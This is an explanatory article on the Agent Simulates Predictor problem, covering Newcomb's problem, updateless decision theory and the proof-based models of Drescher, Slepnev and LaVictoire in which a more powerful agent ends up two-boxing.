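# The Agent Simulates Predictor problem in decision theory

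## What are Newcomb's problem, updateless decision theory and proof-searching agents?

Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. In this variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes and a predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher proposed it in 2010, and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev published it with a formal version in 2011. It came out of attempts to turn updateless decision theory into an exact computer program, and it is hard to state properly without knowing something about the puzzle, the theory and the program.

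### Newcomb's problem

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick with introducing Newcomb's problem to philosophers. You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before you came in, a predictor forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Nozick (1969) imagined the predictor as a being that has often predicted your choices and other people's and, as far as you know, has never been wrong about yours. Your choice and the forecast together determine which of four payoffs you get.

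| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In causal decision theory, you judge an act by what it causes. Your choice cannot change what is already in the box, so whichever column of the table you are in, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls this the simplest argument for two-boxing and supports it with the general principle that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would leave one better off.

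Under evidential decision theory, you judge an act by what you should expect on learning that you had done it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem*. A one-boxer can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while a two-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expectation whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

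One-boxers ask how two-boxing can be rational when two-boxers end up poorer. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that they themselves made the best choice given what was already in the boxes. Philosophers still disagree. The people who developed updateless decision theory side with the one-boxers, for a reason that is easiest to see in a different game. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability p to the other program's cooperating, calculates that cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, and defects. But the reasoner has varied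 its own move while holding the other program's fixed, which is logically impossible because identical programs return identical outputs. If a predictor forecasts your choice by running a copy of you, its prediction is tied to your choice in the same way.

Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, discusses a harder version in which both boxes are transparent. Because you can see the money before you choose, the predictor needs a slightly different rule. In *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, the predictor works out what you would do if you saw the million, and fills the box if you would take only that box. Once you see the million, the evidential argument for leaving the $1,000 no longer applies, because you know the million is there whatever you do next. Causal and evidential reasoners would therefore both take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and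 leaves the box empty for them.

What counts here is a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to each thing you might see. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem* lists the four policies and points out that two of them, those that respond differently to a full and an empty box, leave it unclear how the predictor should fill it. The rule about what you would do on seeing the million removes the ambiguity:

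| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the predictor does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Leaves it empty | $0 |

No policy earns $1,001,000. To get the million you have to be someone who would pass up $1,000 while looking straight at it.

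### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai set out the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In this theory, the agent is a decision algorithm with access to its own source code S and an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output Y, and it compares the options by working out what would logically follow if S returned Y on input X. Every program that runs S, or logically equivalent code, on X would receive Y. Dai treats the physical world as another program that contains S. The agent's choice therefore determines the result of a predictor's simulation of it, although no causal chain runs from the agent to the predictor.

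Updateless decision theory (UDT) is so named because it skips Bayesian updating. An ordinary Bayesian who sees X discards every possible world that conflicts with X and rescales the probabilities of the rest, whereas Dai's algorithm keeps them all. In counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, an agent starts with $100 and a fair coin is flipped. On heads, someone asks the agent for the $100. On tails, a predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it keeps its $100, because it no longer gives the tails world any weight. UDT still gives each world half the weight, so it pays. With a reliable predictor, an agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses ends up with $100 either way.

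McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the definition out in full. Let E range over the possible histories of the programs the agent cares about, and let V(E) be the value the agent puts on a history. The agent also has a function M, its "mathematical intuition", and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that history E would occur if the algorithm returned Y on input X. On receiving X, the algorithm computes for each Y

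EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × V(E), summed over all E,

and returns the Y with the highest result. This is UDT 1.0. It does well in the transparent problem. On seeing the full box, the agent considers what follows if its program returns "take one" on that input (the predictor fills the box, and the payoff is $1,000,000) and what follows if it returns "take both" (the predictor leaves the box empty, and the payoff is $1,000 at most).

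Early in 2010 Dai found a game that UDT 1.0 cannot handle. Someone copies you, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to say A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing otherwise. Copy 1 considers what saying A would imply about copy 2's answer. If it implies that copy 2 also says A, then by symmetry the two always match, and neither answer wins anything. If it implies that copy 2 says B, then by the same symmetry A and B are equally good, so copy 1 breaks the tie in favour of A, copy 2 reasons identically and also says A, and neither gets the $10.

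UDT 1.1 repairs this by choosing a map from inputs to outputs before it looks at the input. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a whole map f in place of X and Y, and the algorithm finds the f with the highest EU(f), then applies it to the input X. The copying game has four maps. Two of them give both copies the same answer and lose, and the other two win. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie between the winning maps in the same way, so one says A and the other B. The *Updateless Decision Theory* page on the Alignment Forum now defines the theory in this second form, in which the optimal agent is the one whose policy is best as judged by its prior beliefs. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, there is nothing to observe before choosing, so a map has only one entry and the two versions agree.

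Neither definition specifies where M comes from. Dai called handling uncertainty about mathematics an open problem and treated M as a subroutine for someone else to supply. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) also worry that doing what your earlier self would have thought wisest makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation, whereas a realistic agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

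### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) does without M. It builds on Dai's theory and on related ideas of Vladimir Nesov and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it replaces judgements of probability with proofs. The world is a program U() that returns a payoff. The agent is a program A() that returns an action, and U() calls A() somewhere in the course of its run. Both are deterministic, and A() has the source code of both. Let 1 stand for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

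```
def U():
    forecast = A()
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The first call to A() is the prediction and the second is the act. A() takes no input and uses no randomness, so the two calls return the same number, and the payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000 cannot occur.

The agent goes through all proofs up to some maximum length, the proof bound, and looks for theorems of the form "A()=a implies U()=u". When it has finished, it takes the largest u on its list and returns the action a that goes with it. Two such theorems are easy to find:

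- A()=1 implies U()=1000000
- A()=2 implies U()=1000

Both theorems follow from the text of U() alone, by substituting 1 or 2 for each call to A(). If U() instead got its forecast from a differently written program, and a short proof showed that this program always returns what A() returns, the same two theorems would follow with a few more lines of proof.

If these are the only theorems of that form on the list, the agent one-boxes and gets its million. But the list might include others. A() returns only one value, so one of the two premises is false, and a false premise implies anything. If the agent one-boxes, then "A()=2 implies U()=5000000" is true, so something has to keep it off the list.

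Which statements an agent can prove depends on its proof system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements such as "A() returns 1" and even "PA proves that A() returns 1". If a program halts, PA can prove what it returns by tracing the run step by step. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, because if PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a system that is consistent but proves something false. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Standard set theory (ZFC) is stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound, and therefore consistent, but it cannot do the same for itself. These differences matter here because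 a predictor may search for proofs too. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that in two models of ASP the agent's system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent.

A reader of Slepnev's post explained why the agent one-boxes if its proof system, PA, is consistent. Suppose the search found a spurious theorem, such as "A()=2 implies U()=5000000". Together with the genuine theorem about action 2, it proves that A() does not return 2. One or two more lines then prove that A()=2 implies any payoff, even a trillion, and the search finds such proofs if its bound leaves room for the extra lines. The agent picks the action with the largest payoff on its list, which is now a spurious one, so it takes an action that PA has proved it does not take. But A() halts, so PA also proves that the agent does take that action, which makes PA inconsistent. If PA is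 consistent, then, the list holds only the two genuine theorems, and the agent returns 1.

The agent's choice rests on conditionals with false premises. This does not lead it astray, because if it found a proof that it would not take some action, it would take that action. The agent cannot use this argument to conclude in advance that it will one-box, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent. It could learn its action by tracing its own search to the end, but such a proof has to go through every proof up to the bound, which makes it far too long to fall within the bound. The argument therefore depends on the bound, and in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) Slepnev objected that the bound is a magic constant which nobody can derive from the world program.

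That later post also shows why it helps to distinguish consistency from soundness. Its agent uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops, and PA cannot trace such an agent's run. If PA proved that the agent does not return 1, and the agent then returned 1, PA would have proved a falsehood without necessarily proving a contradiction. Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" there and changed it to "unsound" after a reader objected.

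The 2010 guarantee is also narrower than it looks, because it covers only the action the agent takes. Another reader pointed out that it gives no clear meaning to the claim that the rejected action would have yielded the payoff the theorem states. The guarantee fails when the agent applies the method to another agent. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High", "Med" and "Low" yield payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. A proof searcher looks for that program's best action, trying the highest payoff first and "Med" before "High". PA easily proves that the program never returns "Med", and therefore that returning "Med" implies a payoff of 3, so the searcher recommends "Med". This time no contradiction arises in PA, since the constant program will not act on the recommendation.

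### Löb's theorem and the five-dollar bill

A valid proof of "if I do a, the payoff is u" that holds only because the agent does not do a is a spurious proof. The 2010 agent is safe from such proofs in Newcomb's problem because of the way it searches. Small changes to the search remove the protection, and the tool for showing this is Löb's theorem. It states that if a system such as PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then it proves P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem reads:

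□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P" only when it can also prove P. Gödel's result is the case where P is a contradiction. If PA proved that no contradiction is provable in PA, it would also prove a contradiction.

Demski and Garrabrant apply the theorem to about the easiest decision there is. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on the table and the agent may take one. U() returns 10 if A() returns 10, and 5 if A() returns 5. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "A()=5 implies U()=x, and A()=10 implies U()=y". If it finds one with x greater than y it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. This looks harmless, but given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. Let P be the sentence

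A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0.

Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent, if it searches long enough, finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5. So U() returns 5, and the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, since A() does not return 10 and a false premise implies anything. Hence if P is provable, P is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, because P is true as a result of the agent acting on it.

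The 2010 agent would not make this mistake. It collects every theorem up to its bound and takes the largest payoff. If it proved that it would not take the $10, it could also prove that the $10 bill is worth a trillion dollars, and it would then take that bill. The agent in the example treats the $10 as a default and needs only one proof to abandon it. Demski and Garrabrant concede that this asymmetry is a bit of a cheat. They also consider an agent that looks at short proofs first and acts on the first ones it finds about what each action pays. This agent does take the $10, because the proofs of the actual payoffs are very short here.

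A short proof can still lead the agent to a bad action, though. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Slepnev then writes a proof supplier that searches for a proof of "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". By the same Löbian steps, such a proof exists, so the supplier finds it and the agent takes action 1. Suppose the program now has to do a long calculation before it returns the payoff of 10. A proof that derives the actual payoffs has to work through the calculation and grows with it. The spurious proof can ignore that branch of the program and stays about the same length, so a search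 that favours short proofs may well find it first. If the calculation turns out to return 0 instead of 10, the agent may still act on the spurious proof, but its choice will then be correct.

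## What did the 2011 post set out?

Slepnev published Agent Simulates Predictor on 19 May 2011 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of UDT took place. Drescher had proposed the problem in April 2010 on a mailing list called decision-theory-workshop. The post quoted Drescher's argument with permission and added a formal version that Slepnev had found about a month before. Slepnev ended by asking whether LessWrong's readers could make progress on such problems, or whether the people on the list should keep working as a "small clique". Slepnev also wrote that Dai had a tentative new decision theory that solved the problem, but did not describe it.

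Slepnev introduced the problem as a case where agents with a lot of computing power sometimes do worse than agents with little. This conflicts with a principle Yudkowsky had defended in August 2009, while working on a related theory, that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power because it can always use less.

### An earlier case from the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a comment under the post, Drescher credited Dai and others, who had already discussed Prisoner's Dilemmas with a similar difficulty. ASP was a distilled version of those.

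In one of Dai's cases, from 2009, two players with similar but not identical programs play a single round in turn, so the second sees the first's move before choosing. For an ordinary Bayesian, seeing the move ends any correlation between the two choices. A UDT player does not update on what it sees, so for that player the correlation remains, and the two can still cooperate.

Dai then gave the second player enough computing power to simulate the first and so calculate its move. Once the second player is certain of that move, the correlation is gone, because correlation requires uncertainty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. With the same payoffs here, the second player earns 1 more by defecting, whichever move it has calculated. The first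 player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of 2.

UDT does not prevent this. It stops the agent from updating on observations, but the simulation happens inside the "mathematical intuition", the subroutine that works out what would follow from each choice, and Dai's theory does not limit what that subroutine may discover. When Nesov asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection, Dai answered that it has no choice. If the subroutine runs an exact simulation, defection follows. A less thorough subroutine might do better in this game, but UDT is a rule for choosing the agent's outputs and takes the subroutine as given. Forbidding simulation altogether would not help either, since a rock-paper-scissors player who can simulate the opponent clearly should. Dai counted the case among the unsolved problems.

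### Drescher's argument

Drescher recast the difficulty as a version of Newcomb's problem, where only the agent has anything to win. The boxes and payoffs are unchanged. The predictor relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power rather than a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent runs UDT and can fully simulate the predictor.

The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it will forecast. From then on, the agent gives that forecast probability 1, and a probability of 1 does not change when the agent supposes that it will act in one way or another. If F is the forecast and a is any action with a probability above zero, then

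P(F given a) = P(F and a) / P(a) = P(a) / P(a) = 1.

So the agent no longer treats the forecast as depending on its choice. It compares the two actions with the contents of the opaque box held fixed, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more. The table shows how the calculation changes the comparison for an agent that initially expected the predictor to be right 99% of the time.

| What the agent knows | Expected from one-boxing | Expected from two-boxing |
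|---|---|---|
| Only that the predictor is 99% reliable | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| That the predictor fills the box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| That the predictor leaves the box empty | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent will two-box whatever its simulation shows, which makes it easy to predict. The predictor cannot simulate such a powerful agent, but it knows that the agent runs UDT and will simulate the predictor. That is enough for the predictor to follow the reasoning in the last paragraph and conclude that the agent will two-box, without knowing which forecast the agent will find. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

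A program whose only instruction is to return "one-box" gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can easily predict what it will do. That is $999,000 more than the agent that can simulate the predictor gets. Discussing the problem in 2010, Slepnev remarked that a human could win in this situation while UDT could not.

Drescher concluded that the agent would do better with another decision theory if that theory one-boxes in this problem and the predictor can work out that it will. An agent that one-boxes for reasons too complicated for the predictor to follow may find the box empty and get nothing, not even the $1,000.

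One reader of the post thought the problem contradicted itself. To work out what the predictor does, we assume it foresees the agent's choice, but to work out what the agent does, we assume the forecast will be the same whatever the agent chooses. But the two assumptions concern different things. The forecast depends on which program the agent is, since the predictor would have filled the box for the one-line program. Given the agent's actual program, the forecast is a definite result that the agent can compute and knows to be correct. One can still dispute whether the agent should hold that result fixed while it considers an action it is not going to take.

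Another reader asked why UDT would not one-box anyway. An agent that can compute the forecast can in effect see into the opaque box, and in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, UDT leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see the million. With transparent boxes, seeing the money is an input, and UDT does not update on its inputs. But in ASP the agent receives no input before it chooses, and learns the forecast while evaluating its options. A map from inputs to outputs therefore has only one entry, and UDT 1.1 does no better than UDT 1.0. Some thirteen years later, Dai likewise described the predictor as reasoning that UDT 1.1 is not updateless about logical facts, so with enough computing power it will simulate the predictor, update on the result and prefer two-boxing.

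### Slepnev's formal version

In his argument, Drescher does not define a "high-level understanding", and he assumes that a weak predictor can complete the reasoning he attributes to it. Slepnev made both points exact by modeling the agent and the predictor as programs that search for proofs.

The agent works like the one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Its proof bound is M. The predictor generates all proofs up to length N, where N is much less than M. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. The predictor also has what Slepnev called an "epistemic advantage": its proof system has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. (M is now a length, and has nothing to do with the mathematical intuition in McAllister's formula.)

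Call the agent's proof system T. The predictor's system is then strong enough to reason about T and also contains the axiom "T is consistent". As a program, the problem looks like this:

```
def U():
    forecast = predictor()
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The 2011 post changes only the first line of the function body in Slepnev's 2010 version of Newcomb's problem. In the 2010 version, that line got the forecast by calling A() itself, so the agent could get its two theorems by substituting 1 or 2 for each call. The 2011 post instead gets the forecast from a different program, which the agent can run to the end.

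The predictor can now prove that the agent will two-box. Slepnev's post gives the argument in a few sentences, and the version below fills in the intermediate steps.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so it puts some definite amount X in the opaque box, either 0 or 1,000,000. The predictor does not yet know which.
2. The agent's bound M is large enough for a proof in T that traces the predictor's whole run. So the agent will find a proof that the box holds X.
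3. A few more lines give the agent two theorems, "A()=1 implies U()=X" and "A()=2 implies U()=X+1000". Both will be on its list.
4. Suppose that the agent nevertheless one-boxes. It takes the action with the greatest proved payoff, so its list must contain another theorem about one-boxing, "A()=1 implies U()=u", with u at least as large as X+1000.
5. U() returns only one number, and u is not X. The two theorems about one-boxing therefore combine into a proof in T that A() does not return 1.
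6. But the agent's search is finite too. If A() returns 1, T can prove that it does by tracing the run from beginning to end.
7. In that case T proves both that A() returns 1 and that it does not, so T is inconsistent.
8. By the extra axiom, T is consistent. So the agent does not one-box, and since it has a theorem about each action to choose from, it two-boxes.

If N is large enough for this argument, the predictor finds a proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty, so X is 0. The agent simulates the predictor, proves that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000, and takes both boxes.

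The steps closely match Drescher's. A theorem about the contents of the box replaces the forecast with probability 1, the difference between X and X+1000 replaces the $1,000 advantage, and a short proof replaces the high-level understanding. The argument uses no probabilities, so the result can't be due to a badly chosen prior.

The predictor must be able to reason about X without knowing its value. Otherwise, it would have to finish its own search to learn what it will put in the box before it could start the argument. Step 1 requires only that there will be some amount, and every later step holds for either amount.

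The theorem that one-boxing pays $0 is a strange one for the agent to rely on, and a later commenter on the model called it spurious. It differs from the spurious theorems about the five-dollar bill, which were derived using Löb's theorem and whose truth depended on the agent acting on them. In ASP, the proof follows the predictor's run to show that the box is empty, without referring to what the agent does. The theorem may still hold only because the agent does not one-box. That depends on what the predictor would have done with a one-boxing agent, which can't be determined from a trace of the predictor's actual run.

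### What each assumption does

M has to be vastly larger than N. A predictor that examines every string of symbols up to length N may have to check a number of strings that grows exponentially with N. With an alphabet of 30 symbols and N equal to one million, that number has about 1.5 million digits. A proof that traces the search step by step is even longer, and M has to be large enough to hold it. If M is too small, step 2 fails. The agent may then have no theorem about what either action pays, and the predictor can no longer rely on the agent to find that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

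The predictor can still predict the agent, because its proof doesn't go through the agent's search. The proof mentions M only as a number, and even a number with millions of digits can have a very short description, such as a power of 30. N therefore only has to be large enough to fit the eight steps above, written out formally, and if it is smaller, the predictor finds no proof.

Two such programs cannot both trace each other, because each trace is longer than the run it describes. So if the agent can simulate the predictor step by step, the predictor has to predict the agent's action in some other way. In Slepnev's model, it uses the extra axiom that T is consistent. Steps 1 to 7 show only that the agent two-boxes if T is consistent, so the predictor needs this axiom to conclude that the agent two-boxes.

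Without the axiom, the predictor would be searching in T itself, and it would not find a forecast. Suppose it found a proof, no longer than N, that the agent will not one-box. The agent searches the same system much further, so it would find that proof too and, like the 2010 agent, take the action that the proof ruled out. T would then be inconsistent. A short proof that the agent will not two-box would make T inconsistent in the same way. The feature that protected the 2010 agent from spurious proofs therefore prevents any weak predictor that reasons only in the agent's own system from proving what the agent will choose in ASP.

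What the predictor then does depends on a rule that Slepnev's post left out. Readers soon noticed that the post did not specify what happens if the predictor finds no proof either way. One of them thought that this was exactly what would happen whenever the agent simulated the predictor, but with the extra axiom the predictor does find a proof, whatever the missing rule is. Step 1 requires only that some definite amount goes into the box. Slepnev later suggested that a predictor with no proof should leave the opaque box empty. For this agent, the possibilities are:

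| Extra axiom? | Rule when there is no proof | What the predictor does | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Proves two-boxing and leaves the box empty | $1,000 |
| No | Leave the box empty | Finds no proof and leaves the box empty | $1,000 |
| No | Fill the box | Finds no proof and fills the box | $1,001,000 |

In the last row, the agent's computing power gets it a large payoff, because the predictor cannot work out what the agent will do and fills the box anyway. In the second row, the agent gets as little as in Slepnev's own version, although the predictor has not predicted anything. The axiom therefore affects the payoff less than one might expect, but it does mean that the predictor leaves the box empty because it has correctly predicted the agent's choice.

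One commenter proposed removing the gap by having the predictor search only for a proof that the agent one-boxes and fill the box if and only if it finds one. Slepnev thought that the agent would still two-box, and the reasoning above supports this. If the predictor's system is sound, it cannot prove that the agent one-boxes, because the agent does not. The box stays empty, the agent proves that it is empty, and two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

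In a later exchange, Slepnev explicitly assumed that the predictor's system is sound, which guarantees that any forecast it proves is right. For an agent whose search is finite, consistency would be enough. The predictor's system can in principle trace the agent's run and prove what it returns, in a proof far longer than N, so the system would be inconsistent if it also proved the opposite. Step 6 relies on T being able to do the same, so it would fail for an agent whose run T cannot trace, such as the one with a halting oracle.

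### Why the agent does not stop early

The agent could get the million if it stopped searching early enough and one-boxed in a way that the predictor could verify. One reader asked why it could not simply choose not to predict the predictor, knowing that the predictor would foresee this. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to create a general theory that solves this case automatically, and that the existing formalizations of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". The 2010 agent examines every proof up to M in every problem, and the simulation of the predictor is one of those proofs, so the agent never decides whether to run it.

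A reader of the 2011 post suggested letting the agent reason about the consequences of relying on its own proofs. If it proved that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000, it could choose a shorter proof that leads to $1,000,000. Someone replied that the agent might well be able to prove this, but that current versions of the theory gave it no way to act on the result. The agent could find the long proof and still succeed by ignoring it. However, its rule is to take the greatest proved payoff on the list, regardless of which proof each theorem came from. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that would automatically do what the reader suggested when the situation called for it, and conceded that the one in the post did not.

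The same limitation explains why the agent never finds the theorem it needs, that one-boxing leads the predictor to forecast one-boxing. According to Slepnev, the agent does not "know" that it will use only a small fraction of its computing resources searching for the proof. A predictor with a small bound can recognise a one-boxer only if a short argument settles what the agent will do. But from the agent's point of view, its choice depends on everything it might prove up to M, and it cannot assume that later proofs will make no difference.

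### Is the extra axiom fair?

Another reader objected that the predictor's epistemic advantage might be unfair, because the agent gets no matching axiom about the predictor. But giving the agent such an axiom would make both systems inconsistent. Let P be the predictor's system, and suppose that P and T each prove the other consistent. If T were inconsistent, some finite proof in T would end in a contradiction. P could verify that proof and so prove that T is inconsistent. Since P also proves that T is consistent, P would be inconsistent too. T can carry out this reasoning and, since it proves that P is consistent, it also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is then inconsistent, and the same argument with the systems exchanged shows that P is too.

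At most one side can therefore prove that the other's system is consistent. Slepnev gave that ability to the side with less computing power. Later versions use PA and ZFC instead of the extra axiom, and the agent's payoff depends on which side gets ZFC, the stronger system.

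## How do the later proof-based versions differ?

In Slepnev's 2011 model, the agent can examine much longer proofs than the predictor, and the predictor has an axiom that the agent lacks. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, published by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire on 19 May 2015, covers both ways of dividing these advantages between the agent and the predictor. In each case, one program has more computing power, and the other has axioms strong enough to prove that the first program's proof system is sound. If the agent has the stronger axioms, it one-boxes and gets the million. If it has more computing power, it two-boxes and gets $1,000, as in Slepnev's model.

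The second of these results was a rediscovery. LaVictoire had quoted Drescher's argument from Slepnev's post without reading the half that contains the formal model. Slepnev pointed out the similarity in a comment. LaVictoire agreed, explained that the later post had been written in a hurry, and credited Slepnev in an edit dated the same day. The version in which the agent succeeds was new.

### The programs

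U() is the same as in 2011, and the other two programs look like this:

```
def A():
    for u in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:
        for proof in agent_proofs:
            if proof shows "A()=a implies U()=u" for some a:
                return a
    return 2

def predictor():
    for proof in predictor_proofs:
        if proof shows "A()=1": return 1
        if proof shows "A()=2": return 2
    return 2
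```

The agent goes through its proofs up to four times, looking for the best payoff first, and acts on the first suitable proof it finds. A proof of a larger payoff therefore always takes precedence over a proof of a smaller one, as with the 2010 agent. If the search finds nothing, the last line of each program makes the agent two-box and the predictor leave the box empty. The post thus settles a question that Slepnev's post had left open.

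One program searches all proofs in PA, however long, while the other searches proofs in ZFC up to length N. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, but PA cannot even prove that ZFC is consistent.

An agent that searches all of PA's infinitely many proofs for one payoff would never get to the next, so it needs a halting oracle. The agent uses the oracle only to determine whether a statement has a proof, as in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. It writes a program that searches PA for a proof of the statement and halts if it finds one, then checks with the oracle whether that program halts.

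### The lemma

Both results rest on the same lemma. Let P be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that P halts within k steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of

P()=1 if and only if PA proves that P()=1,

and the same holds for 2. "Short" means about log k symbols, which is roughly what it takes to write down the number k.

If PA proves that P()=1, then P()=1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if P()=1, then PA can prove this by tracing P's run, although *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* calls the result "a long and boring proof".

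ZFC can prove once, for all programs, that PA can trace any finite run. Applying this result to P avoids writing out that long proof. If P runs for a trillion steps, PA's trace has at least a trillion symbols, but the ZFC proof needs only the number one trillion, written out, and a few more lines of argument.

LaVictoire estimated that the length of PA's proof is at most a fixed multiple of k. A commenter pointed out that the number of symbols, which determines how long a proof takes to find or check, grows faster than that. The obvious proof describes the computer's memory after every step. A program that has run for k steps may have filled about k cells of memory, so k such descriptions can take about k² symbols, or 10²⁴ for the trillion-step program. The commenter was not sure of the exact rate but expected it to be some power of k.

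The lemma still holds after the correction, because ZFC has to prove only that PA's proof exists. The correction would affect a version in which the program searching PA has its own length limit, which would have to allow for the longer trace.

In both of LaVictoire's cases, P is the program that searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and it runs for far more than N steps. But the number of steps has a very short description, as the bound M does in Slepnev's model, so for large enough N the lemma's proof is well under the limit.

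### An agent with stronger axioms

LaVictoire calls the successful case "agent trusts predictor". The agent searches ZFC up to length N, and the predictor searches all of PA.

1. The agent's search is finite, so the lemma applies to A(). ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does, and another short proof of the same for two-boxing.
2. If the agent one-boxes, then, PA proves it. PA is sound, so it does not also prove that the agent two-boxes, and the predictor fills the box. If the agent two-boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty for the same reason. ZFC can prove all this, so it has short proofs of "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000".
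3. The agent first looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000. Suppose it found one for two-boxing. It would two-box, and ZFC could prove that by tracing its run. ZFC would then prove both that U() returns 1001000 and that it returns 1000, which is a contradiction. A proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 would lead to a contradiction in the same way. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds neither.
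4. The agent next looks for a proof that some action pays $1,000,000. It cannot find one for two-boxing, again because acting on it would make ZFC inconsistent. It does find the theorem about one-boxing from step 2, so it one-boxes.
5. PA can trace the agent's run, so the predictor eventually finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. It fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

Here the predictor's search is certain to find a proof eventually, so the predictor needs no halting oracle and never has to leave the box empty for lack of a proof.

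The agent one-boxes without learning that the box is full. If ZFC had a short proof that the box was full, the agent would soon have a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, which step 3 rules out. The agent proves only that the forecast will match its action, whichever action it takes. In Slepnev's 2010 version of Newcomb's problem, this match was obvious from the text of U(). In LaVictoire's version, a different program makes the forecast in a different proof system, so the agent's proof of the match relies on the lemma.

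### An agent with more computing power

Now let the predictor search ZFC up to length N, while the agent searches all of PA with the help of a halting oracle.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so the lemma applies to the predictor. ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that it does. The same goes for leaving it empty.
2. Suppose that the box is full. Then PA proves that it is full, and therefore that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent looks for that payoff first, so it two-boxes unless it acts on a PA proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000. But one-boxing never pays that much, so if the agent acted on such a proof, PA would have proved something false. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so ZFC can conclude that the agent two-boxes.
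3. Suppose instead that the box is empty. Then PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000. A proof that either action pays more, or that one-boxing pays $1,000, would again be false if the agent acted on it. So the agent two-boxes in this case too.
4. ZFC has now proved that the agent two-boxes whatever is in the box, and the proof is short. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.
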